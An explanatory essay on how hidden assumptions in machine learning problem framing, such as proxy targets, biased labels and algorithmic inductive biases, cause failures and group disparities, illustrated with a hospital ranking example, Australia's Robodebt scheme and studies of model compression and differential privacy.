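# Hidden assumptions in machine learning problem framing, and how they cause failure and bias

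## What a hidden assumption is

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Banks use such rules to sort loan applications, and hospitals use them to identify patients at risk. These systems depend on their code and also on claims about the world, such as that the recorded quantity is the one that matters or that next year's cases will resemble last year's. A hidden assumption is a claim that must be true for the system to serve its purpose but that is either unstated or untested. Many hidden assumptions enter during problem formulation, when people turn a practical goal into a task for a model, which includes deciding what to predict, for whom and from which data. If one of these assumptions is false, the system can fail the people who rely on it even when the software runs without errors.

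### A hospital looks for patients to help

Imagine a hospital that looks after 10,000 people with long-term illnesses and has 200 places on an extra-care programme, in which a nurse phones each patient every week and helps with medicines and appointments. The hospital wants to give the places to the patients who need them most, but it keeps no record of need. Its data team therefore decides to predict something the hospital does record, the number of days each patient spends in hospital over a year.

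The team uses supervised learning, which means learning from examples that come with the answer. For each patient from past years it has a row of features, facts available on 1 January such as age, diagnoses and earlier visits. It also has a target variable, the days in hospital over the twelve months that followed. In the notation of Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, xᵢ stands for the features of patient i and yᵢ for the target. A model is a function f that takes the features and returns a prediction, f(xᵢ). A loss function scores how far the predictions fall from the records, and a common one adds up the squared errors:

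L(f) = Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

If the model predicts 4 days for a patient who spent 7, that patient adds 9 to the loss. A miss of 10 days adds 100, so large errors count far more than small ones. Training searches a family of functions the team has chosen for the one with the lowest loss.

A model can reach a low loss on the training data by memorising the rows, so the team keeps some patients out of training and scores the finished model on them. This is the held-out test. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes an imaginary lender that splits its records on 1000 people into 600 for training, 100 for comparing candidate models and 300 for the final test. Suppose the hospital model's predictions are off by a day and a half on average in its held-out test, and everyone considers this good. The team then ranks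 this year's patients by predicted days and offers the places to the top 200.

### The argument behind the system

The hospital has in effect made an argument, even if nobody wrote it down. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with practitioners, treats an assumption as a premise in an argument, something a person relies on to reach a goal. The study takes this idea from informal logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* entry describes as an attempt to build a logic suited to real-life reasoning. Hitchcock (1985) observes in *Enthymematic Arguments* that most people who argue leave out an assumption their conclusion needs.

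The philosopher Robert Ennis divided hidden assumptions into "back-ups" and "gap-fillers". *Unstated Premises* (Burke, 1985) illustrates both with the argument that a glass of wine cannot be port because, if it were, it would be sweet. The argument leaves out the back-up that port is sweet, which supports the stated premise. It also leaves out the gap-filler that this wine is not sweet, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

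The hospital's stated premise is that the model predicts days in hospital to within a day and a half on average. Its conclusion is that the 200 patients with the highest predictions should get the places. One back-up is that the records count the days correctly. The gap-fillers are more numerous:

1. Days in hospital are a good measure of need.
2. Past admissions followed need, and did not depend much on how far a patient lived from the hospital or how many beds were free.
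3. The same features point to the same number of days in every group of patients.
4. This year's patients resemble the ones in the records.
5. The patients in greatest need are also the ones whom a weekly call can help.
6. Staff will use the ranking to fill the programme and for nothing else.

On Ennis's account, these are premises because the conclusion loses some of its support if any of them is false. The good test score doesn't show whether days in hospital measure need, because the test compares predictions only with days in hospital. Need is what Suresh and Guttag call a construct, an idea that nobody can observe or record directly, and days in hospital are a proxy, a measurement used in its place.

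One objection is that perhaps nobody on the team ever thought any of these six sentences. *What is an Assumption?* (Delin, Chittleborough and Delin, 1994) supports this objection, because it defines an assumption as a constraint on thinking and calls the sentence that expresses it a postulate. A data scientist who never thought of any measure except hospital days did not consider the first claim and accept it. This is a good reason to doubt that people can state their assumptions on request. It is a weaker objection to the premise account, because Mothilal and colleagues allow an analyst to infer an argument that the practitioner never spelled out.

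That permission has a drawback, since more than one argument may fit the same act. Mothilal and colleagues work through an entry in the documentation for PaLM 2, a Google language model. The developers answered "No" when asked whether they had given priority to any subgroup among the people who labelled their data. If the goal was inclusive hiring, that answer depends on unstated premises, and Mothilal and colleagues reconstruct three of them: that the world already offers equal representation by default, that doing nothing is better than raising or lowering a group's share, and that hiring that favours no group turns out inclusive. But a system's assumptions depend on what people use it for. A developer could reply that inclusive hiring was never the goal, and the answer would then need none of the three premises. Likewise, if the hospital wanted only to forecast how many beds to staff,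 it would not need to assume anything about need or about the value of a telephone call.

### Bugs, value judgements and limitations

A coding bug is a mismatch between what a program does and what its specification requires. If the hospital's software counts a transfer between wards as an extra day, a programmer can find the error without learning anything about patients. Checking the code against its specification doesn't reveal a false assumption. Slides for a Carnegie Mellon University software engineering course express the relation as ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ, meaning that the specification and the assumptions about the environment must together guarantee the requirement.

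The course's example, Lufthansa Flight 2904, shows how hard it can be to tell a hidden assumption from a bug. The aircraft ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. The requirement was that reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, should be available if and only if the plane is on the ground. Software cannot sense the ground directly, so the specification required 6.3 tons of weight on each landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. Neither condition held for several seconds after touchdown. The code met its specification, so in the narrow sense there was no bug. But an engineer could fairly call a specification that fails on a wet runway defective, and many people would call that a bug too. It is still more useful here to treat the failure as a hidden assumption, because fixing it required knowledge of how planes land.

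Value judgements differ from assumptions in that no data could show them to be false. Whether the places should go to the sickest patients or to those with most to gain is a value judgement. The choice of a squared loss is a less visible one, because it penalises an overestimate of three days as much as an underestimate of three days, although missing a patient may do far more harm than making an unnecessary phone call.

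The claim that days in hospital measure need is harder to classify because it contains both a value judgement and a factual claim. The value judgement is about what "need" means, including whether a person in constant pain at home needs more help than a person with frequent short stays. Hellström and colleagues point out that choosing a target variable sometimes creates a new concept, such as "creditworthiness". Once the hospital has defined need, whether days in hospital track it is a factual question, which clinicians could examine by assessing a sample of patients.

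A documented limitation can still be a hidden assumption, because writing an assumption down does not test it. Mothilal and colleagues invent a product manager, Meena, whose model finds that a tuberculosis drug will work best for young adults in the suburbs. In the limitations section, she discloses that she considered only one source of data, a federal agency, because it was familiar. Her readers still do not know whether another source would have changed the finding. In *Self-Claimed Assumptions in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2021) collected assumptions that developers had recorded in the code comments of nine widely used frameworks. They warn that people who are unaware of certain assumptions can run into failures and security holes. A limitation stops being a hidden assumption when somebody checks it, or when users narrow what they do with the system so that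 they no longer depend on the assumption. Our hospital does neither if it writes that its data come from the main site and then ranks patients at a second site without checking whether the ranking works there.

### The meanings of "bias"

People often discuss false assumptions as "bias", a word that causes much confusion. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) use it neutrally for any deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. A self-driving car that learned only from Pittsburgh streets may fit Pittsburgh well but the United States badly. In the employment figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, but whether either reflects an injustice depends on moral standards and on facts beyond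 the percentages.

Statistical bias is deviation from a statistical standard, such as the true value of a quantity in a population. Statisticians sometimes accept it deliberately, because a slightly biased estimator may vary much less from one small sample to the next. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that leads a learning algorithm to favour one pattern over another that fits the data equally well. Hellström and colleagues trace this usage to a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Neither term implies wrongdoing, but in news reports "bias" usually means systematic disadvantage to a group of people, and it is clearest to keep the word on its own for that meaning.

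A rule that looks neutral can still disadvantage one group. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons to start. In US census data from 2000, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people. Alphabetical order was safe in Toronto only if all the classes could start together, which was an assumption about staffing that made no mention of race.

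Stinson also distinguishes where a bias is from who is responsible for it. Programmers with good intentions can build a biased model, and a biased data set does not show that the people who gathered it behaved badly. Also, not every false assumption produces bias. If the hospital's weekly calls turn out to help nobody, the programme fails all 200 patients equally.

### Where assumptions enter

*Bias in Computer Systems*, a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, gave an early account of how design assumptions produce bias. It distinguished preexisting bias, which comes from society, from technical bias, which comes from technical constraints, and from emergent bias, which appears in use, for example when users lack an ability that the designers took for granted. Stinson considers these categories too coarse for current systems and tests them on Street Bump, a phone app that detects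 bumps in the road during car rides and reports them to the city for repair. Wealthier neighbourhoods have more smartphones and so send more reports. This bias fits all three categories, because the inequality existed before the app, the app works only on certain phones, and the users differ from the ones its designers expected.

Suresh and Guttag sort by stage instead, and arrive at seven sources of harm. For the hospital, each corresponds to something it would have to assume:

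| Source of harm | Where it enters | What the hospital would have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world the data describe | Past inequalities in health and care may safely carry over into the ranking |
| Representation bias | Choice of population and sample | The records include enough patients of every kind the programme will serve |
| Measurement bias | Choice of features and target variable | Days in hospital reflect need equally well in all groups |
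| Aggregation bias | Choice of a single model for everyone | The same features mean the same thing in every group |
| Learning bias | Choice of objective and training method | Lowering the total error does not sacrifice accuracy for small groups |
| Evaluation bias | Choice of test data and scores | The test patients resemble the ones the hospital will rank |
| Deployment bias | Use of the predictions | Staff use the ranking for the purpose the team had in mind |

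Most of these assumptions belong to the framing of the problem, so they would remain even if the team switched to a better learning algorithm. Learning bias, by contrast, comes from the algorithm. Suresh and Guttag cite research in which compressing models to save space preserved what they had learned about frequent features at the expense of rare ones. Hellström and colleagues note that infinitely many functions fit any given data set perfectly. Most of these functions are useless on new cases, so an algorithm needs assumptions to choose among them. *Position* (2026), a paper on visual learning without labels, accepts that learning without assumptions is neither feasible nor desirable, and gives this as a reason to make them explicit.

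Aggregation bias involves both problem framing and the choice of learning method. It comes from assuming that p(Y′|X′), the probability of each outcome given the recorded features, is the same in every group. The hospital makes this assumption during framing, when it decides to use one model for everyone, but a learning method that accounts for group differences can sometimes correct the problem.

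The seven stages also leave out the first step, choosing the problem. Suresh and Guttag start from data collection, whereas Stinson's list of places where bias can enter starts with problem selection. Her example is a project to predict "criminality" from photographs of faces. Before anyone collected any records, our hospital, too, had decided to allocate its places by prediction rather than, say, at a family doctor's request.

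It matters which assumption is false because the remedy depends on it. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women. She adds more women's records, and the model improves. A colleague finds that his hiring model gives women low scores and tries the same remedy, but nothing changes. His labels are ratings by people who marked women down, and extra data from the same source repeats their judgement. Collecting more data corrects a poor sample, but it relies on the features and labels already being acceptable.

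## Why correct code can carry a false assumption

Programmers check code by comparing it with something else, such as a specification, a list of expected answers or a set of records. If that something rests on a false claim about the world, the check can come out clean and the system can still fail. The argument has three premises:

1. Code is correct when it does what its specification requires.
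2. If a program serves a purpose in the world, its specification depends on claims about the world.
3. Ordinary tests compare the code with the specification, or a model's predictions with recorded outcomes, and so take those claims for granted.

It follows that code can be correct, and can pass every ordinary test, while one of the claims is false.

Some people use "correct" more broadly, to mean that software does what its users need. By that definition, correct code cannot carry a false assumption, but this changes little in practice, because nobody can establish this broader correctness by examining the software alone. The premise that specifications rest on assumptions about the world also has exceptions. A routine that sorts a list of numbers needs no assumptions about patients or wages, unlike software that ranks a hospital's patients.

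The premise about tests covers only "ordinary" tests, such as code review, unit tests and the held-out test, which don't check whether days in hospital track need. A hospital could check this by asking clinicians to assess a sample of patients. The argument shows only that such failures can happen and does not show how often they do.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed in this way with a rule simple enough to work through by hand. People wrote the rule rather than training a model on examples, so the scheme was not machine learning. The lawyer Raymond Sun notes in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that it "was not technically an AI system".

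Between 2015 and 2019 the Department of Human Services used the scheme to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the calculation. The department took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department demanded money back unless the person could show that they had not under-reported. The rule assumed that people earn the same amount every fortnight of the year.

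A casual worker who stays on one employer's books all year might earn $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income. Her annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. The department would wrongly infer that she had hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, or $13,000 in all, even though the tax record and the arithmetic were correct.

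Something similar happened to a security guard whose complaint appears in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments. The guard worked irregular shifts and said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. He confirmed his annual income online because the figure was correct, and the department billed him $3,777.43. After he supplied more detail about his earnings, the debt fell to zero.

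Such people were common. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, analysed government data for the public inquiry into the scheme and summarised the results on the website Austaxpolicy. Among benefit recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment payment had a stable income over the year. Of those whose income varied, more than 90% had periods when it differed from their average by more than $100 a fortnight.

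Glenn's review largely took the assumption for granted. He found that the program's business rules "accurately capture the legislative and policy requirements" and that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. Yet his report records that the law tests income fortnight by fortnight, that the department's own guideline warned of wrong results where income varied, and that the department had never modelled how many debts would be too high. Glenn's method was partly at fault, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that an official had also intentionally misled his investigation.

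The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, concluded that averaging income was both inaccurate and in breach of the Social Security Act. Both failures arose because the law required each fortnight's actual income, and an average matches that figure only for people with steady earnings.

The assumption was not new. The department told Glenn that it had averaged incomes since the early 1980s, but its guideline allowed this only after staff had tried every other way to find the real figures, which they could require employers to provide. The new system dropped that step. The department had investigated about 20,000 cases a year by hand, and it expected to carry out about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. Automation therefore removed the check that had limited the harm from a doubtful assumption, and exposed far more people to it. The government has since paid more than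 $2.4 billion, including $475 million in compensation that a judge approved in June 2026 for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

The department ran a pilot in 2015 in which 69.6% of interventions resulted in a debt. But staff calculated those debts by apportioning annual earnings, so the number of debts could not show whether people owed the money.

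### Why the held-out test misses the error

Testing a machine learning model against records can fail to reveal errors in those records. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, point out that test data are often labeled by the same process as the training data. The score then measures how well the model predicts the label, which may differ from the true outcome. They write that when both sets contain the same errors, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes".

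Suppose a health service tests a model on 1,000 people, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. Each group contains 100 people who need care. The service has recorded this need for all 100 in group A but for only 50 in group B, because the other 50 live far from a clinic and never saw a doctor. The training data have the same gap. The model uses distance from a clinic as a feature and learns to match the records perfectly.

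| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 |
| People in need | 100 | 100 |
| People with recorded need | 100 | 50 |
| People the model flags | 100 | 50 |
| Accuracy against the records | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy against the truth | 100% | 90% |
| Share of people in need whom the model finds | 100% | 50% |

The model scores 100% on its test but misses half of the people in need in group B. Worse, the score would lead the team to reject a better model. A model that identified all 200 people in need would differ from the records on 50 of them and score only 95%.

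Real models rarely match their records perfectly, but the problem remains when they don't. Let R be the recorded outcome, with 1 for recorded need and 0 for none. Let T be the true outcome and X the features, and let E stand for an average. Among people with the same features x, a prediction c has this average squared error:

E[(R − c)² | X = x] = Var(R | X = x) + (E[R | X = x] − c)²

The first term on the right is the spread of the records, which c does not affect. The second is smallest when c equals E[R | X = x], the average record among people with those features. Training on squared error therefore pushes a model towards the expected record. The formula does not contain T, so nothing pushes the model towards E[T | X = x], the expected truth.

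Suppose the distance feature is removed, and the remaining features still identify the 100 people in group B who need care but don't show which of them saw a doctor. Only half of these people have recorded need, so the model with the lowest squared error predicts 0.5 for each of them, while it predicts 1 for people in equal need in group A. A service with 100 places would then give all of them to group A based on these predictions. On the test, half the people with a prediction of 0.5 would have recorded need, so the team could easily attribute the remaining error to chance.

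For yes-or-no outcomes, the gap between the expected record and the expected truth has a simple form:

E[R | X = x] − E[T | X = x] = P(R = 1, T = 0 | X = x) − P(R = 0, T = 1 | X = x)

The right-hand side is the probability of a false entry minus the probability of a missed case. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber et al., 2023) shows that predictions have a statistical bias unless these errors cancel exactly, and that a larger sample does not reduce this bias. Random errors need not cancel. If clerks reverse one entry in ten at random in a group of 500 with 100 people in need, they lose 10 true cases and add 40 false ones, so the records list 130 people in need. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) suggests that errors in outcomes get little attention because researchers often assume they are random noise.

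A better score would not solve the problem, because no score computed only from the features and records can show whether the records are complete. In one possible world, group B has only 50 people in need and all of them are recorded. In another, it has 100 and the records miss half. The features and records are identical in both worlds, and training and testing use nothing else, so the team would get the same model and the same score in either one. To tell which world it is in, the team needs outside information, such as a survey of people who live far from a clinic. The proof depends on training and test labels sharing their errors, so a test with independently checked labels could expose the gap.

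Researchers can measure the effect by creating the errors themselves. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports experiments on models that outline objects in images, using deliberately corrupted outlines and keeping clean ones for comparison. At one level of corruption, outlines that were too large made the accuracy gap between two groups look like 8.28 when the true gap was 1.65. Outlines that were too small made the gap look smaller. A team that relied on the faulty outlines could therefore overestimate a small disparity or overlook a real one.

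### Other ways for a system not to work

False assumptions about records are only one reason AI systems fail to work. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argue that scholars, journalists and policymakers often debate whether a system is ethical without first asking whether it works. They use case studies to sort failures into four classes. The table lists these classes, and its last column adds a false assumption that could lead to each.

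| Class of failure | What it covers | A false assumption that could lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Tasks that no system can do, in principle or in practice | A photograph of a face contains evidence of "criminality" |
| Engineering failures | Faults of design or implementation, and missing safety features | People earn their annual income in equal fortnightly instalments |
| Post-deployment failures | Breakdowns under new conditions, deliberate attacks or unforeseen interactions | This year's patients resemble last year's |
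| Communication failures | False, exaggerated or misleading accounts of what a system can do | The product does what its seller advertises |

Implementation faults are the only items in the middle column that correct code directly rules out. The classes also overlap. Robodebt, for example, had a faulty design, and officials misdescribed it to the people meant to scrutinise it.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces this taxonomy and applies it to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. It warns that some problems appear only in realistic use, so even an informative evaluation of a model cannot show whether a product works. This concern is broader than mislabelled data because it applies even when every test label is correct.

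### Objections to the argument

Software engineers have long separated verification, which checks a program against its specification, from validation, which checks whether it meets its users' needs. The same logic applies here, and Robodebt was a failure of validation. In machine learning, the distinction is easier to miss. The held-out test is closer to verification, because it compares predictions with the recorded target variable. But it looks like validation because it uses real cases that were not in the training data, and practitioners even call one portion of their data the "validation set". A model can pass the test and still lack validity, which means that it does not estimate the quantity its use requires.

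In the older software, a person wrote the averaging rule, and anyone with access to it could read and dispute it. The health service's model picked up from the records the pattern that people far from a clinic need no care, without anyone on the team writing that rule. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's warning that more complex AI in future government programs could do greater harm and make it harder to understand how failures arose.

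Another reply, that the fault lies in the data, is partly right, since complete records would have led the health service's model to the missing 50 people. Some records are also plainly defective. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) notes that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, make more errors on darker skin. But the same paper argues that nobody can tell from the data alone whether labels have this kind of problem, because it depends on what the model is supposed to predict. The security guard's tax record was an accurate record of annual income, and the bills were also accurate in the health-care algorithm that went wrong by using cost in place of need. To know which data need fixing, a team must first say what it wants the data to measure and ask whether they do, which means examining the assumption. Better data would still not remove every problem, because learning algorithms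 can add bias of their own.

The third objection is that a competent engineer would notice the false assumption. Some people who worked on Robodebt did notice it, but it was hidden from the ministers who approved the scheme. The department's guideline described the risk, and the Royal Commission found that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that the proposed use of averaging was unlawful. The Royal Commission also found that the Cabinet proposal mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacles, a finding the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces. The National Anti-Corruption Commission itself found that an official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal.

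Robodebt's flaw is also easy to see for anyone who has worked irregular shifts. A machine learning engineer may have no such experience to draw on, and as the two worlds show, the test results won't reveal the flaw. Competence offers limited protection. In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, Biderman and Scheirer (2020) say that every pitfall they describe, including neglected assumptions, has come up in their own work. Biderman has withdrawn submitted papers and has had to tell users that models she developed could not be used in practice. Two researchers' accounts don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that it affects careful people too.

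Researchers also sometimes notice an assumption without testing it. Biderman and Scheirer describe studies that claim to detect people's gender from their handwriting, walk or skin texture. They observe that many of the researchers admit these features do not determine gender but continue anyway. Similarly, *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) reports that fairness papers commonly acknowledge that their labels might be biased but rarely measure whether they are.

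For budget measures that check whether people have received the right payments, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the responsible agencies document the basis for their assumptions and give it to the finance department to test. It also recommended that government make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts.

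## Assumptions built into learning algorithms

The people who wrote Robodebt's rule introduced its false assumption. In machine learning, the learning algorithm introduces further assumptions, which concern the form a learned rule can take, how the algorithm adds up errors and how strongly it favours simple rules. A team can adopt all of them by accepting a software package's default settings.

### Why an algorithm needs assumptions

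Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use bowls of oatmeal to illustrate the problem. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose somebody has tried six kinds and disliked them all. Of the other two, both could be tasty, neither could, only the first could, or only the second could. All four possibilities fit the six bowls equally well. Whatever an algorithm predicts about the last two, it is entirely right in one of these possibilities, half right in two and entirely wrong in one.

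To predict that the last two kinds are also nasty, the algorithm needs an assumption, such as that similar bowls taste alike. This assumption is its inductive bias. Tom Mitchell argued in a 1980 paper that a learner without such a bias could not go beyond the examples it had already seen.

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved a general version, the no-free-lunch theorem. If we average over every possible labelling of the unseen cases, counting each equally, every algorithm gets half of its yes-or-no predictions wrong, even an absurd one. On this average, choosing the model that predicts best on data held back from training does no better than choosing the one that predicts worst.

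Wolpert said explicitly that his no-free-lunch theorem does not mean all algorithms are equally good in practice. The theorem depends on counting every labelling equally, which amounts to assuming that past cases tell us nothing about new ones. Wolpert argued that users must show that the real world favours their algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has to justify the equal weights. Even without equal weights, any algorithm that works from data alone fails on some problem where another algorithm succeeds.

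How much this matters depends on the problems people actually face. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a general bias towards simple patterns is enough for any problem with structure. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that real problems share a good deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit it. These are good reasons to trust machine learning in general, but much weaker reasons to trust one hospital's model, because a bias that suits most patients may not suit all of them.

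Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that many standard algorithms need two inputs, the data and a family of rules to search. These algorithms have mathematical guarantees that, with enough data, they will find a rule close to the best one in the family, but even the best one may be poor.

### Four common assumptions

Most supervised learning assumes that the examples are independent of one another and come from the same distribution. When a hospital trains a model to predict who needs a bed, the loss function adds up errors as if each patient were a separate piece of evidence. If a flu outbreak put 300 patients in hospital one winter, training would count them as 300 independent examples, although they all came from a single event that may not happen again.

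Algorithms also usually minimise the average loss, so small improvements for many people can outweigh a large increase in error for a few. A change that lowers the squared error by 1 for each of 900 patients and raises it by 8 for each of the other 100 counts as an improvement.

A third assumption is that one relationship fits everyone, which is the source of aggregation bias. For example, a simple linear model adds the same number of predicted days for each earlier hospital visit, whoever the patient is.

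Finally, most algorithms favour simpler patterns. Developers often enforce this through regularisation, which penalises complicated rules so that a model does not memorise chance patterns in its training data. The penalty most strongly discourages patterns that hold only in small groups, because such a pattern adds as much complexity as a common one but reduces the total error by much less.

### One slope for two groups

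A small example shows how these assumptions work together. In 90% of people an outcome y equals a measurement x, and in the other 10% it equals −x. Within each group x has an average of 0 and an average square of 1. A team fits the model f(x) = wx, with one slope w for everyone. Its average squared error is:

L(w) = 0.9(1 − w)² + 0.1(1 + w)²

The derivative is 2w − 1.6, so the error is lowest at w = 0.8. The majority's average error is then (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the minority's is (1 + 0.8)² = 3.24, 81 times as large. The average over everyone is 0.36. Predicting 0 for every person would have given an average error of 1 in each group, so the model looks useful on a held-out test even though it is worse for the minority than predicting 0.

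Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions would not help, because the formula for L(w) would stay the same. With equal numbers from both groups, the best slope would be 0, which would give both groups an error of 1 and make the model useless. Minimising the worse-off group's error instead of the average error also gives a slope of 0. Using absolute errors instead of squared ones moves the slope to 1, which is perfect for the majority but even worse for the minority.

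Fitting a separate slope for each group, 1 and −1, removes the error completely. To do this, the team needs a record of who belongs to which group and a formula that lets the slope vary by group. If the team only adds group membership to the linear formula as an ordinary extra term, the slope stays at 0.8, because that term can only move a group's predictions up or down by a fixed amount. Without the record, 0.8x is the best prediction that any algorithm can make from x.

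Real groups rarely have exactly opposite relationships. If the minority's slope were 0.5, the best single slope would be 0.95, and the errors would be 0.0025 for the majority and 0.2025 for the minority. The ratio would still be 81. In real data, random variation that affects everyone would lower it.

### Underestimation

Researchers have found that algorithms can also distort the patterns in real data. Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, distinguish "negative legacy", which is bias already present in the data, from underestimation, in which a model predicts a desirable outcome for a minority group less often than the data contain it. Their score compares the two rates:

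US = P(Ŷ = 1 | minority) / P(Y = 1 | minority)

The underestimation score is the rate at which a model predicts an outcome divided by the rate at which it was recorded, so a score below 1 means underestimation. *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) gives an example from census data in which 11% of women earned more than $50,000. It compares a model with 50 decision trees to a simpler one with five. The two were almost equally accurate, at 86% and 85%, but the simpler model predicted a high income for only 6% of women, a score of about 0.55. It therefore nearly halved a rate that may already reflect unequal treatment.

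This happens partly because these models give yes-or-no answers. Suppose a model cannot tell 100 women apart, and 40 of them have high incomes. The most accurate single answer is "no" for all of them, which is right 60 times and produces a score of 0. A more detailed model might separate the 40 from the rest. Blanzeisky and Cunningham's simulation of 5,000 university applicants fits this explanation. Underestimation grew when they added noise to the applicants' scores, when they strengthened regularisation, and when admissions and successful minority applicants became rarer.

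The effect does not always occur, and it does not always harm the group concerned. In another of Cunningham and Delany's datasets, the simpler model underestimated reoffending most for white defendants, which would have worked in their favour. Cunningham and Delany also ran seven algorithms with largely default settings on two small datasets, and the three based on decision trees showed no underestimation. They add that tuning could considerably improve the other four.

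### Compression and privacy

In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, Hooker (2021) argues against the belief that a model merely reflects its data. Researchers accept that their design choices affect accuracy, and Hooker sees no reason why those choices wouldn't also affect the errors of different groups. She compares training to building a house from a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms. Her main evidence comes from studies of compression and privacy protection.

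Developers compress models to run them on cheaper hardware, often by pruning, which sets many of a network's weights to zero. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which the model wrongly classified people as blond rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women.

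These percentages exaggerate the difference because the rate for men started very low. It rose from 0.93% to about 1.4%, while the rate for women rose from 4.1% to about 4.4%. The rate at which the model missed blond hair rose by 40% for women and only 8% for men, and total error rose by about a quarter for both. The results by age are clearer, with total error rising by 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones. The study gives good evidence that a stable accuracy can hide changes in which groups the errors affect, but weaker evidence that the rarer group always fares worse.

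Later results are also mixed. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, pruned image models to less than 10% of their weights without substantially increasing bias, but bias grew when they pruned further. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed layers from the part of a speech recogniser that processes sound. Removing two of 32 layers reduced the share of words the system got wrong from 21.6% to 21.1% overall but raised it from 27.2% to 28.1% for Black speakers, so a team that checked only the overall figure would have seen an improvement. Removing eight layers widened the gap between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points, but the ratio between their error rates barely changed because both rates nearly doubled. Gaps between accents in a second collection of recordings did not clearly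 widen.

Compressing a language model can change many of its responses while barely changing its average bias score. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes a study by Hua and colleagues of 50 models compressed by quantization, which stores weights at lower precision. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased, while average bias scores changed by less than 2%. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) similarly found that stable averages could hide opposite shifts for different groups. They also tested whether compression erased rare facts first, but found that models lost a larger share of their accuracy on well-known facts. This counts against a general rule that compression sacrifices whatever is uncommon. The direction of the change also depends on what is measured. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*,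 Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) report that quantization can make text less toxic while slightly increasing stereotypes.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a trained model. During training, each example produces a gradient, a set of suggested changes to the model's weights. Private training shortens any gradient above a fixed length and then adds random noise. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) tested this on images of handwritten digits, after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Switching from ordinary to private training lowered accuracy from 97% to 77% on 8s, but only from 99% to 98% on 2s.

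A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the model had few chances to learn from them. In a run without privacy protection, the average gradient for 8s initially had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for common digits. Limiting gradient length to 1 cuts a gradient of length 12 to a twelfth of its size and one of length 3 to a third. The limit therefore shrinks gradients most for the examples that the model has learned least well, and the noise can obscure much of what remains.

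Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, retested whether private training widens gaps between groups, using tables of personal data and images. It did on some datasets and not on others, and a wider gap in accuracy did not always come with a wider gap on other measures. Choosing training settings specifically for the private model, which earlier research had suggested could avoid the problem, sometimes helped but was not reliable.

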